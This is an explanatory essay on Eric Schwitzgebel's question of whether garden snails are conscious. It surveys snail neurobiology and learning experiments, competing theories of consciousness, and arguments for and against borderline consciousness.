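# Schwitzgebel's garden snail: can we say whether a simple creature is conscious?

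## What did Schwitzgebel ask about the garden snail, and what is the animal like?

The common garden snail, *Cornu aspersum*, is an air-breathing gastropod familiar to most people who grew up in a temperate climate. In *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, asks whether the snail has any experiences at all. He uses the snail as a test case for the larger question of how widespread consciousness is in the universe.

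Schwitzgebel allows three answers to whether garden snails are conscious: yes, no, and *gong*, his name for the view that the question has no yes-or-no answer. He argues that all three are somewhat plausible before we consider any theory of consciousness, and that they remain so afterwards because the theories assume much of what is in dispute and rely on reports from only one species, humans.

Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody can now say whether the snail is conscious. Gong is the view that the question has no yes-or-no answer, however much we learn. It is a claim about the snail, or about the word "conscious", rather than about what we now know, so someone can accept Schwitzgebel's conclusion and think gong false. He does not argue that gong is correct. He raises difficulties for it, and ends the paper "completely baffled by the case of the garden snail".

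### What "conscious" means here

The topic is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences of some sort. There is "something it's like" to be a conscious creature, in the phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. This is different from wakefulness, intelligence and self-knowledge, and a creature might have experiences with very little intelligence or self-knowledge.

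Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by example. His positive examples are the sting of a stubbed toe, a tune stuck in your head, the sound of music, a surge of anger at mistreatment, and a vivid mental picture of your own house from the street. His negative examples are the regulation of the heartbeat, the release of growth hormone, and the early stages of visual processing. These processes also take place in the brain, so location in the brain can't distinguish the positive examples. Schwitzgebel trusts the reader to pick out the most obvious property that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

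A functional definition of consciousness, which says what a state has to do to count as conscious, would be easier to apply, but Schwitzgebel thinks it begs the question. Defining "conscious" as "able to introspect" rules the snail out before anyone has looked at it, and defining it as "responsive to its surroundings" rules the snail in just as easily. A reader made roughly this point in the comments under Schwitzgebel's blog post *Are Garden Snails Conscious?* (2018), and concluded that the answer depends entirely on the choice of definition. Schwitzgebel agreed that those definitions give those answers, but replied that it is still unclear whether the snail has a stream of experience.

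### Yes, no and gong

If the answer is yes, the snail has experiences, though perhaps very simple ones, such as the feel of the surface it crawls across, the smell of its food, or something unpleasant when it is injured. It might have them all the time or only now and then, and through several senses at once or only one.

If the answer is no, there is nothing it is like to be a snail. It would still retract its tentacles and change its food preferences with experience, but it would feel nothing, as most people suppose is true of a toy robot or a mushroom. A leading snail researcher told Schwitzgebel that garden snails might be "intricate, fascinating machines".

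The answer "gong" is named after *The Gong Show*, an amateur talent contest in which a gong cut short the worst acts. The question of whether a snail is conscious might deserve the same treatment because it rests on a false presupposition or because the concept of consciousness is broken. Or the concept might be sound but the snail might fall in a grey zone, like a shade between green and blue that is neither clearly green nor clearly not green.

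### Why a snail, and how the essay grew

Schwitzgebel places the snail "somewhere in the middle of the middle" of the things that might be conscious. Most people already have an answer for dogs and for protons, and would sooner reject a clever argument than give it up. Schwitzgebel himself is moderately confident, mostly from common sense, that dogs are conscious and protons are not. People agree less about snails. When he polled his Facebook friends in 2018, some said yes, some said no, and some thought it "the stupidest question". The third response was the origin of the answer he calls "gong".

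He reported the poll and first set out the three answers on his blog, The Splintered Mind, on 20 September 2018. On 11 October he argued in a second post, *Two Problems with Extending Theories of Consciousness* (2018), that theories cannot easily settle the matter. By 23 October he had a full draft, which he announced in *New Essay in Draft* (2018). The journal *Philosophical Topics* published the paper in 2020, and a revised version became chapter 10 of his book *The Weirdness of the World*.

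The thesis hardly changed between versions, but some details did. In the manuscript's abstract, theories of consciousness rely "partly" on dubious extrapolation from one species, while the published abstract of *Is There Something it's Like to be a Garden Snail* has "crucially". The paper also suggests that a snail might have several separate streams of experience, perhaps one for each main cluster of nerve cells. This idea appears under the answer "gong" in the paper, but Schwitzgebel moved it to "yes" in the book. It fits better there, since a snail with several streams of experience would contain consciousness.

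### The nervous system

The snail's central nervous system contains about 60,000 neurons. (The September 2018 post gives 40,000, but the paper and the book give 60,000.) The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302, which biologists have mapped one by one. An ant or a fruit fly has about 250,000.

These central neurons sit in several clumps, called ganglia, most of them in a ring around the oesophagus. How closely the ganglia work together matters to several theories of consciousness, but Schwitzgebel found no good figures for the connections between them in this snail or its near relatives. The cells resemble ours, with some differences. A typical vertebrate neuron receives signals on one side and sends them out on the other, whereas a snail neuron usually receives and sends signals on both sides. Snails and vertebrates use the same small-molecule transmitters, including serotonin and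 acetylcholine, but most of the snail's larger signalling molecules are different.

The snail has roughly another quarter of a million neurons outside its central nervous system, about four times as many as inside it. Most are in the upper pair of tentacles and end there, passing a reduced signal inward along fewer fibres. Schwitzgebel notes that theorists usually assume such sensory neurons have no bearing on consciousness, but he thinks their relevance is unclear.

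The upper tentacles also carry the eyes, which seem to register only light, dark and the direction of a light source. A snail finds its way mainly by smell and touch. The upper tentacles may be better at picking up scents on the wind, and the lower pair at smelling food and the ground. A snail can also sense which way is up and will climb to escape a puddle.

In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a finger touches the tip of a snail's tentacle and the tentacle retracts. Does the snail feel the touch? Much of the withdrawal reflex does not need the ganglia. When researchers cut the central connections in dissected garden snails, pathways outside the central system still produced between 45 and 75 per cent of the response to a touch on the snout. The response can also fade with repetition without the central system, though it cannot become more sensitive without it. The retraction by itself is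 therefore weak evidence of experience. The more interesting evidence concerns what snails learn.

### What snails and slugs can learn

Some of the most striking results come from slugs, which are close enough relatives of the snail for Schwitzgebel to use as evidence. Gelperin (1975), in *Rapid food-aversion learning by a terrestrial mollusk*, gave the slug *Limax maximus* a tasty new food and paired it with carbon dioxide poisoning. Some slugs learned to avoid the food after a single pairing and still avoided it without error three weeks later. They mostly refused it on smell alone.

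In *Differential Conditioning to a Compound Stimulus and its Components*, Hopfield and Gelperin (1989) trained slugs of the same species to avoid a mixture of two odours that they find attractive from birth. The slugs developed a strong aversion to the mixture but remained strongly attracted to each odour alone. An animal that summed its reactions to the two odours could not do this. The result led Hopfield and Gelperin to reconsider how their computer model of slug learning represented mixtures. However, Schwitzgebel notes that when the two odours came from separate sources placed near each other, the slugs avoided the single odours as well.

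In 2006, a group at the University of Oviedo in Spain published an experiment on the garden snail itself. It relied on the fact that snails lower their tentacles when they feed and, after some training, also lower them at a smell that has accompanied food. The experimenters divided 24 wild-caught snails into two groups. For six days, one group smelled apple and pear together for ten minutes a day, and the other smelled them an hour apart. Every snail then ate carrot in the presence of just one of the two odours. Finally, the experimenters presented the other odour, which had never accompanied food, and counted how often each snail lowered its left upper tentacle in two minutes.

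Snails that had smelled the fruits together lowered the tentacle clearly more often. They had linked apple with pear before either odour signalled food, and when one later did, they responded to the other as well. Schwitzgebel calls this "second-order" learning. Psychologists would call it sensory preconditioning and reserve "second-order" for a procedure in which the animal learns about food first. The Oviedo group also ran that procedure, with banana and strawberry as the new odours, and it worked too.

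Farley, Jin and colleagues reviewed the field in *Chemosensory conditioning in molluscs* and found many studies in which simpler processes made the results hard to interpret. A snail may react less to a smell because it has grown used to it, or more because it is hungrier, without having learned any association. The Oviedo group tested for this. When tested with the smell of apple, snails that had earlier eaten carrot while smelling it lowered the tentacle 6.8 times on average. The average was 2.7 for snails that had met apple and carrot an hour apart, and 4.0 for snails new to the smell. If the trained snails had simply failed to get used to apple, they should have responded like the snails new to it, but they lowered the tentacle more often. Each group had only six snails, but this is the right comparison for testing that explanation.

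A snail that has smelled an odour several times without consequence is slower to learn that the odour means food. Muñiz-Moreno and Loy (2022), in *Context specificity of latent inhibition in the snail Cornu aspersum*, showed that this effect depends on the surroundings. Snails that were exposed to the odour under one light regime and trained under another responded as much as snails with no earlier exposure.

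Snails' responses to unpleasant events also depend on place. In the 2019 study *Experiments with Snails Add to Our Knowledge*, snails received electric shocks while on a floating ball. Before training, a touch on the ball made their tentacles shorten by about 7 per cent, and after training by 57 per cent. On a glass surface, where they had received no shocks, the shortening stayed between 6 and 8 per cent. The experimenters call the procedure "fear conditioning", but they measured tentacle length, and people who deny that snails are conscious can accept all these results.

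The research of 2025 and 2026 is mostly about the chemistry of memory. *Importance of Modulating Kynurenic Acid Metabolism*, a 2025 review, proposes testing dementia drugs on *Helix pomatia*, a close relative of the garden snail, partly because drugs reach its ganglia easily. A 2026 follow-up, *Biochemical and Pharmacological Studies on Kynurenic Acid Metabolism*, again uses tentacle lowering to measure learning. In *A proposed GABAergic pathway in the feeding neural network*, also from 2026, pond snails received fifteen seconds of sugar solution, then immediately fifteen seconds of potassium chloride, which they dislike, to turn them against the sugar. According to the methods section, the university required no ethical approval for work on this species. Ecologists study fear itself. In *Life as a fearful snail*, Yan and Szeligowski (2026) introduce a study of whether a freshwater snail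 generalises its fear from one danger to others.

### Courtship, homing and competing needs

Garden snails do much more than react to smells. Land snails keep a home range and return to it to rest or hibernate. Schwitzgebel cites a 1989 paper by Hans Lind, according to which *Helix pomatia* uses detailed long-term memory to return to its hibernation sites.

Garden snails also weigh one need against another. They stop eating when they are full. Whether they feed or mate depends on how starved and how sexually aroused they are, and they withdraw less readily from a touch while mating.

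Mating takes several hours. Each snail is both male and female. The two touch heads and upper tentacles, draw apart, circle, often taste each other's slime trails, and meet again, sometimes biting. Either may break off. Later one fires a "love dart", a mucus-coated spear about a centimetre long, at the other, which fires back tens of minutes later. About one dart in three pierces the skin. A hit causes at least mild damage and occasionally punctures a vital organ, but courtship continues whether or not the darts hit. To copulate, both snails must insert their penises into each other at the same time, which can take dozens of attempts.

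The darts seem to help a snail's sperm compete with sperm from other mates. A garden snail normally mates with several partners before it lays eggs, and it digests more than 99 per cent of the sperm it receives. Partners whose darts hit are more likely to fertilise the eggs, possibly because the mucus protects their sperm from digestion. To lay its eggs, the snail digs a shallow hole in soft soil with its foot, keeps its head in the hole for several hours and then covers the eggs. It adjusts this routine to the soil and to disturbance, and may take over another snail's abandoned nest.

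Schwitzgebel is clearly impressed that an animal with 60,000 neurons can do all this, but he says its repertoire is narrow compared with that of a bird or a mammal. Pigeons can learn long sequences of novel actions, and monkeys can budget and trade in a simple coin economy. Nobody has shown anything similar in snails. Schwitzgebel takes this lack of evidence as evidence that snails don't have such abilities, though he promises to recant if someone discovers that they do.

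## Why do arguments and theories fail to decide between yes and no?

People who agree on all these facts about the snail can still disagree about whether it feels anything. Schwitzgebel first gives one argument for yes and one for no, neither of which needs a detailed theory of consciousness. He then turns to the leading theories.

### The slippery-slope argument for yes

Schwitzgebel suspects that most readers will lean towards yes. A snail explores, remembers, combines information from several senses and courts its mates, and we can easily imagine that it feels something as it does so. He supports this intuition with an argument adapted from the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

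The argument starts with dogs, which most people think are conscious. Dogs react to sights, sounds and smells in complex ways, so their sensory experiences are presumably complex too. That makes dogs unlikely to be the simplest conscious animals, and there should be simpler creatures with simpler experiences. The same reasoning applies to mice, ravens, lizards, toads, salmon and honeybees, which also have complex senses.

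Someone who wants to place the limit of consciousness at toads could hold that it disappears suddenly, so that toads of one genus have rich experiences while toads of another genus, with nearly the same senses, have none. Or they could hold that consciousness fades along the series of species while the senses stay sharp, so that some lizards take in a detailed visual scene but have only a trace of visual experience. Schwitzgebel finds neither option attractive, so he looks for the limit further down. Chalmers suggests that it might be as low as a thermostat, which processes a single bit of information. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist on going that far, but he thinks it plausible that the limit is somewhere below the snail.

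The argument is weaker for snails than for toads. A sudden loss or a fade-out seems odd because the animals in question have such rich senses, but a snail's eyes detect little more than light and dark. The argument also assumes that complex senses bring complex experiences, and people who answer no dispute that.

### The case for no

Schwitzgebel offers three models to help readers imagine an animal that reacts without feeling. The first is a person in dreamless sleep, who turns over to get comfortable and wakes if bumped, though many people think such sleepers experience nothing. The second is a toy robot that responds to light and touch. The best ones store "memories", but few people think they feel anything. The third is the enteric nervous system, the network of about half a billion neurons that lines the human gut. It helps control digestion and can keep working when cut off from the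 brain. It is not clear that this network has any experiences of its own, although it has more than 8,000 times as many neurons as the snail's central nervous system.

All three models are open to dispute. For instance, some researchers think we do have experiences in dreamless sleep. The models also only make "no" imaginable. To argue that "no" is correct, Schwitzgebel turns to two features that human experience always seems to have, which he calls luminosity and subjectivity. Consciousness is luminous if having an experience always involves some awareness of having it. It is subjective if every experience seems to belong to someone, an implicit "I" with a point of view.

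If consciousness requires either feature, complex senses are not enough. Only creatures that can represent themselves as having experiences would be conscious, so the slippery slope would stop with them. Dogs and chimpanzees might do this without words, but a snail probably could not, unless the required self-representation is very simple.

Schwitzgebel doubts that even human experience always has these features. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) explains why introspection can't settle the matter. When you notice an experience, you thereby know about it. If you also had experiences you never noticed, introspection would miss them. He compares inferring from introspection that all experience has these features to visiting a masonic lodge and concluding that everyone is a freemason.

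### Do you feel your feet in your shoes?

Schwitzgebel distinguishes five ways in which consciousness might be sparse or abundant. Few or many things in the universe might be conscious. A conscious creature might be conscious nearly all the time or only now and then. At any one moment, it might have experiences through one or two senses or through many. Its experience within a single sense might be narrow or wide. For example, a reader might see only the words in focus, or the whole page and the room around it. Finally, a creature might experience few or many kinds of property. Perhaps we see only colours and shapes, or also see that something is a tree.

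A view about human experience can affect what someone thinks about snails. For example, you may feel your feet in your shoes all day, or only when you think about them. You can't find out by checking, because checking may produce the feeling, much as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. If you do feel them all day, experience doesn't require attention or self-reflection, and a snail might easily have it. If you don't, your nervous system handles a lot of touch without any experience, and perhaps a snail's nervous system handles everything that way.

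### What the theories imply about the snail

According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when its content is widely available to other processes in the mind, such as memory, planning and speech. Information does travel widely through the snail's central nervous system and allows the animal to act as a unit. Whether this counts as a global workspace depends on how many processes must share the information, and which ones. As the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020), the theory doesn't settle this because its evidence comes from human adults, whose workspace supplies speech and reasoning about other minds. If consciousness requires all of that, no other animal is conscious, but if any broadcasting network is enough, very simple robots are. The threshold presumably lies in between, but to locate it we would first have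 to know which animals are conscious.

Higher-order theories build on luminosity, holding that a state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. They most naturally imply that snails are not conscious, but the answer depends on what counts as the right kind of self-representation. As Schwitzgebel points out, an ordinary computer can read the contents of its own memory, so it meets an undemanding standard, and a snail's nervous system might too. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans defends a demanding version, in which a creature becomes conscious by learning to model itself as one agent among others. That would exclude all but the most socially sophisticated animals.

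Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, requires much less. On this view, sensory processing is conscious when signals loop back and influence one another in the right way, even if the result never reaches memory or speech. Snail neurons form some loops, but Schwitzgebel notes that the activity in them doesn't closely match either the conscious or the unconscious kind in humans. The theory is based mainly on studies of human and monkey vision, and it has no criterion for how much looping, or what kind, would be enough in an animal built so differently.

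Integrated information theory comes closest to a plain yes. It equates consciousness with the integration of information, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Even some tiny networks of logic gates have a little Φ and so, on this theory, a little consciousness. But it is hard to say what in the snail would be conscious. In standard versions of the theory, a part of a system cannot be conscious if the larger system around it integrates more information. The snail as a whole could therefore be conscious if its ganglia work closely together, but if the links between them are weak, each ganglion might have its own experiences while the snail has none. Nobody can calculate Φ for most systems, and Schwitzgebel found no good figures for the connections between the ganglia.

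Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look instead at what an animal can learn. Their marker of consciousness is unlimited associative learning, the ability to learn about a practically endless variety of new combinations of stimuli and new sequences of actions, and to build on what has been learned. They think this ability goes together with seven features of consciousness, including unified perception, goals, and a sense of one's own body. On their account, vertebrates, insects and octopuses have the ability, but the sea hare *Aplysia*, a marine relative of the snail, does not, because it can only link simple stimuli to fixed responses.

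In their 2019 book, Ginsburg and Jablonka place *Helix* snails and *Limax* slugs in a "gray area" between these groups. (Biologists formerly assigned the garden snail to the genus *Helix*.) They think these animals may have very low-level consciousness. They are admitting that they don't know, not claiming that the question has no answer.

Schwitzgebel thinks that the snail exposes a huge gap in Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory. An animal's learning could fall anywhere between limited learning, which stops at simple stimuli, and unlimited learning, which has practically no bounds. Slugs have learned to avoid a mixture of two smells while still liking each smell alone, but nobody has shown that they can go on combining things indefinitely. Even rats have limits. They readily link a taste with sickness, or a light and a noise with an electric shock, but have much more trouble linking a taste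 with a shock, or a light and a noise with sickness. Ginsburg and Jablonka do not say how far along this range an animal must be before it is conscious.

### The common ground problem

More precise thresholds would not end the dispute, because a theory also has to persuade people who started with a different view of how widespread consciousness is. At one extreme, panpsychist philosophers hold that even the smallest particles have experiences. At the other, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2000 that dogs have none.

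Schwitzgebel suspects that most people reject panpsychism simply because it implies that protons are conscious. The sparsest theories meet the same resistance because they imply that dogs are not. He doesn't think this is unreasonable, but it means that people choose theories partly by what they already believe about which things are conscious. This is circular, because we need a good theory to find out how widespread consciousness is, but can't recognise one without already knowing roughly the answer.

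Someone who believes that consciousness is rare can admire integrated information theory but refuse to apply it to snails, treating Φ as a useful measure of something other than experience. Someone inclined to think snails are conscious can likewise refuse to apply unlimited associative learning, and ask why a conscious creature should need flexible goals. Schwitzgebel thinks most philosophical disputes are easier to settle than this one. In ethics, for example, modern readers agree with much of what Confucius taught, so they have shared judgements to argue from.

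A reader of *Two Problems with Extending Theories of Consciousness* objected that a theory needs only some clear cases to start from, and no assumption about how common the thing is. We can investigate what makes hair brown without knowing how many people have brown hair. This is a fair correction to how Schwitzgebel puts the problem, but the problem remains. We can easily test a theory of brown hair on new cases, because anyone can see whether hair is brown. The clear cases of consciousness are mostly humans and animals much like us, and every serious theory already fits the human ones. The theories disagree about creatures like the snail, and nobody can check whether a snail is conscious by looking at it.

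### The narrow evidence base

Schwitzgebel thinks that even if everyone accepted a single theory of human consciousness, we still could not confidently apply it to snails. Researchers can observe behaviour and nerve cells directly, but to connect them with experience they rely on people who notice or report what they are experiencing. Virtually all of this evidence comes from humans. Experiments on monkeys add only a little, and their interpretation depends heavily on theory.

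Suppose we learned that human consciousness involves three features of the brain, and then found three roughly similar features in the snail. We would still have to decide whether they were similar enough for the snail to be conscious. In humans, we could vary a feature and ask people whether their experience changed, but we can't ask a snail. Two people could therefore accept all the same data and still disagree, one answering yes because of what the snail shares with us and the other answering no because of the differences.

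Researchers who are more hopeful about testing for consciousness also recognise the danger of studying only humans. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues compare this to building a theory of the chemical elements by studying only copper.

### Birch's search for clusters of abilities

Birch thinks we can make progress without first choosing a theory. He assumes only that conscious perception makes certain mental abilities easier to use than unconscious perception does. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis and argues that it is compatible with all the popular theories. Researchers would identify these abilities in humans and then look for the same cluster in other animals.

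Birch suggests three candidates. The first is trace conditioning, in which a person hears a tone and feels a puff of air in the eye a second later. People learn to blink at the right moment only if they are aware of how the tone and the puff are related. The second is rapid reversal learning, adjusting quickly when a signal's meaning changes. In a 2018 experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea, people saw arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear. When the experimenters reversed the relationship, people who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials, but people who perceived them only unconsciously did not. The third, learning to connect information from different senses, has weaker support because experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether it requires consciousness.

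A sceptic could reply that an animal might do all these things without feeling anything. Birch therefore proposes a further test using masking, which keeps a stimulus from reaching consciousness in humans, for example by quickly following it with another image. If masking a stimulus stopped an animal from doing all three kinds of learning at once but left simpler learning intact, as in humans, Birch thinks consciousness would be the best explanation.

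Birch's main example is bees, and even for them the evidence is incomplete. Bees are good at reversal learning. They can link a smell to a reward that arrives about five seconds later, though nobody has shown that they learn the length of the delay. Bumblebees trained on a circular or cross-shaped pattern of scent later prefer the same shape when they see it. But when he wrote, nobody had tested whether masking affects any of these abilities in bees, and he declined to say whether bees are conscious.

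If snails turned out to have the whole cluster of abilities, and masking switched those abilities off, people who now answer no would have a serious result to explain, but they could still answer no. Birch argues that critics who doubt such evidence could ever bear on consciousness are disputing the whole cognitive science of consciousness, including the human part. But someone can accept that these abilities are linked to consciousness in humans and doubt that the link holds in snails, which is again the problem of the narrow evidence base.

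A snail might also have only one or two of the abilities, which Birch says would be weak evidence, or none. *Can a marker approach exclude?* reports that if an animal has none of them, some people, including Birch, would conclude that it probably isn't conscious, while others, including Schwitzgebel, would draw no conclusion. After all, on recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory, a creature could have experiences without being able to learn any of these things.

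### Learning from the thermometer

The history of the thermometer offers some hope of escaping the circle between theories and cases. Scientists needed a thermometer to test a theory of temperature, but they had no better instrument to check the first thermometer against. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang has described how they solved this problem in small steps. They began with what felt hot or cold and noticed that fluids expand as they get hotter. They could then use the fluids to correct their sense of touch when it misled them, as when a lukewarm object feels cold to a hand that has just been in warm water. Different fluids expand in different patterns, so scientists compared many measures and used each to correct the others, until both the instruments and the theory were reliable.

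Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea propose a similar approach in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* (2020). They use the example of hepatitis, which doctors once diagnosed from signs such as jaundice and fever. By studying which signs occurred together, researchers found that there was more than one disease, and then identified the viruses responsible. Doctors now test for the viruses to correct diagnoses based on symptoms. Similarly, researchers could start with accepted signs of consciousness, such as verbal report and deliberate action, find out what else accompanies them, and look for the underlying cause. If there is a single cause, consciousness is what philosophers call a natural kind, a real grouping in nature like gold or water. In *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science* (2024), McKilliam presents this kind of reasoning as an alternative to testing theories against each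 other, which he thinks may do things in the wrong order.

Bayne and Shea discuss objections close to both of Schwitzgebel's problems. They answer the worry about starting points by arguing that nearly all researchers accept verbal report, intentional behaviour and memory of past events as signs of consciousness. They add that groups that begin with different signs should converge if there is a natural kind to find. But this agreement is mostly about humans. A panpsychist and someone who doubts that dogs are conscious can both accept verbal reports as good evidence and still disagree about an animal that makes none.

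Bayne and Shea answer the worry about relying on humans with the example of nitrogen. All the nitrogen we ordinarily encounter is a gas, but once chemists understood what nitrogen is, they could see that it becomes a liquid under other conditions. Similarly, if we understood how consciousness produces its signs in humans, we might see which signs are peculiar to us. This is a good answer if the underlying cause is general, such as a way of processing information, because researchers could then look for it in the snail's ganglia. But if they found only a simplified version, they would again have to decide whether it was close enough to the human one.

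Researchers also disagree about the order in which to study different creatures. Bayne and colleagues recommend starting with healthy adults, then harder human cases such as infants and people with brain injuries, and only then other species and machines. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), want to include a wide range of animals from early on. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, reply that someone must still choose which animals "make the cut", and admit that they find the choice difficult too. Deciding whether to include the snail is close to the original question of whether it is conscious.

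Schwitzgebel accepts that the strategy might eventually work. He thinks we can reasonably hope that the different measures will converge, or that their failure to converge will teach us something, as when chemists discovered that air is a mixture. But he calls a theory that applies to every possible creature "a distant hope". His disagreement with Bayne and Shea is largely about how long the work will take and how far beyond humans it can reach. Thermometers became trustworthy at temperatures too high to touch because different measures agreed there. No comparable agreement exists for snails, and Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that there are no tests for consciousness for many of the populations that most need them.

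Even if Bayne and Shea's strategy succeeded completely, it might not produce a yes or a no. They point out that natural kinds can have borderline cases, so the snail could turn out to be one.

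## Could there be no yes-or-no answer?

Schwitzgebel considers several reasons why the question about the snail might have no yes-or-no answer, and takes some more seriously than others. One is that the snail might be a borderline case.

### A broken concept, several minds or a grey zone

The question might have no yes-or-no answer because the concept of consciousness is flawed. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with three other terms. If someone tells you that "planimals" include oaks, trout and monkeys but not elms, salmon or apes, you can't say whether a snail is a planimal, because the category is a jumble. If his Australian niece asks whether a centre-right politician who favours free markets is a "liberal", the answer depends on what she means by the word. If someone points at a square and defines a "squangle" as that sort of three-sided thing, the definition makes no sense. Some philosophers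 think that "consciousness" is flawed too, because they think the word implies something false, such as that experience is immaterial.

Schwitzgebel admits that this is possible but doesn't believe it, and he assumes in the rest of the paper that he and the reader share a sound concept.

The paper's suggestion that a snail might have several streams of experience draws on research on humans. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that people have two streams of consciousness after surgery that almost completely disconnects their brain hemispheres, although they mostly act as one person. The links between a snail's ganglia might be proportionally just as thin. Schwitzgebel also wonders whether each upper tentacle has experiences of its own. He later moved the possibility of several streams under "yes", where it belongs.

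The last way to defend gong is to say that the concept of consciousness is sound but the snail is in a grey zone. That is different from being slightly conscious. Schwitzgebel compares consciousness to money. If all you own is a nickel, you definitely have some money. Likewise, if a snail has a nickel's worth of consciousness and you have millions, the snail is conscious and the answer is yes. A grey-zone case would be more like having your last nickel on the table as a creditor comes to collect it.

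In 2020, Schwitzgebel couldn't say what the equivalent would be for consciousness, and he knew of no well-developed theory of it. In *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), he had written that he saw no plausible place for a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious animals, except perhaps between humans and all the rest. Even that line would be hard to draw among our ancestors, such as *Homo habilis*. Yet he couldn't make sense of a vague line either. He could picture a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, neither clearly in nor clearly out, but he couldn't picture a creature that was neither clearly conscious nor clearly not.

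### The argument for borderline consciousness

By August 2021 Schwitzgebel was defending borderline consciousness on his blog, and he did so again in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false that experience is present* (2023). He begins with four options, one of which must be true. Eliminativism is the view that nothing is conscious, and panpsychism is the view that everything is. If some things are conscious and others are not, either a sharp line divides them, which he calls saltation, or there are borderline cases, which he calls indeterminacy.

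Schwitzgebel argues that most people who accept eliminativism or panpsychism still face the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases, so his argument doesn't rely on the fact that most people find both views hard to believe. A panpsychist who thinks that every electron is conscious must still decide which combinations of particles are conscious. If every combination is, however scattered, then each particle in your body belongs to so many conscious systems that the number has about 10⁷⁹ digits. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some combinations are conscious, so they need a boundary between those combinations and the rest.

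Eliminativists usually object to an idea of consciousness that involves something immaterial or otherwise mysterious. They can still accept that some ordinary psychological property is present when you stub your toe and absent when your brain releases growth hormone. Schwitzgebel calls this property "quasi-consciousness" and asks whether it has a sharp boundary.

To choose between the two remaining options, he assumes what he calls mainstream naturalism, the view that consciousness arises from biological or functional processes of the kind scientists study. Such processes nearly always come in degrees. Baldness does too, and no single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald. Some properties do have sharp boundaries. An electron, leaving aside some complications of quantum theory, is either in its lowest orbital or not. But the leading theories of consciousness appeal to things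 that come in degrees, such as how widely information spreads in the brain, how flexibly an animal learns or how well it represents itself. None of them gives a reason to think that consciousness begins at one exact amount. Schwitzgebel concludes that consciousness probably has borderline cases, unless something makes it start suddenly.

### Two ways to keep a sharp line

Perhaps consciousness appears suddenly once its physical basis reaches a certain point, just as water cools gradually and then freezes, or a beam bends gradually under a load and then snaps. Schwitzgebel calls this the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View. He first points out that even freezing and snapping take a little time, so someone who rules out borderline cases altogether needs a sharper change than these.

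The view also faces a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so you can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness always began like this, we should always see many changes in the brain and behaviour at the same moment. We see something similar when people wake up, but consciousness doesn't begin there, because people have experiences when they dream. They also report dreams from different stages of sleep, and patients under anaesthesia pass through various intermediate states. There is also no evidence of a sudden switch in the development of a foetus, or of a gap between animals with all the signs of consciousness and animals with none.

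Someone who thinks there is always a yes-or-no answer could reply that consciousness begins suddenly while little else changes. But then consciousness would make almost no difference to memory, attention or action, and we could learn little about when it begins from the evidence we use to study it. It would also change abruptly without a similarly abrupt change in the physical processes that were supposed to explain it. Schwitzgebel accepts that people may often become conscious suddenly, but his opponents need it to happen every time, which is much harder to show.

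The second way to keep a sharp line is to make the first step tiny. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View, the simplest conscious creature has only a tiny amount of experience, like a visual field that has shrunk to a single grey dot. The step from no experience to that much is sharp, but so small that we wouldn't expect to notice any other change alongside it.

It is hard to find a creature with only a penny's worth of consciousness. As in the slippery-slope argument for "yes", a lizard with any conscious vision presumably sees more than a dot, and even a snail's senses are not the simplest possible. Defenders of the view must therefore either look for the penny in something like a thermostat, which brings them close to panpsychism, or accept that some animal has detailed senses but almost no experience.

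Borderline consciousness also weakens the slippery-slope argument, because consciousness no longer has to vanish suddenly or shrink to a trace somewhere above the snail. A lizard, for example, could take in a detailed scene and be a borderline case of consciously seeing it.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that even "bald" has an exact boundary, at some number of hairs that nobody can discover. On their view, a borderline snail would be either conscious or not, but we couldn't know which. Schwitzgebel offers them a modified conclusion, that "conscious" is more like "green" than like "in the lowest orbital", whatever the right account of "green" is.

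### Can anyone conceive of a borderline case?

The main objection is that borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. We can imagine that a snail feels something or that it feels nothing. But as *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) explains, when we try to imagine something in between, we imagine either a faint experience, which is still an experience, or none. Waking up groggy isn't an example of an in-between state, because a person who feels confused is definitely having an experience.

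Michael Antony developed this into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). We conceive of borderline cases of baldness by imagining a series of people with less and less hair. Antony argues that consciousness has nothing comparable to hair that we could vary. If the series is made of experiences or points of view, every member that has any is already conscious. If it is made of brain states, we are assuming a theory of what consciousness is, and our ordinary concept doesn't include one.

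Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, thinks Antony's version has serious flaws and offers another. He argues that whenever something is a borderline case, there must be a description of it that can show a fully competent speaker why. For example, in a room of ordinary European men, "five foot ten" shows why someone is a borderline case of "tall". Simon then appeals to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences. If zombies are conceivable, however fully we describe a snail's nervous system, we can conceive of something that fits the description and definitely feels nothing. The description therefore can't show that the snail is a borderline case.

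Simon thinks descriptions of experience don't give us a clear borderline case either. Suppose you listen to quieter and quieter sounds until you can't tell whether you heard anything. That might be a borderline case, but you might also have stopped hearing the sounds at an exact point without noticing. He allows that we might one day develop new concepts that let us describe borderline cases properly.

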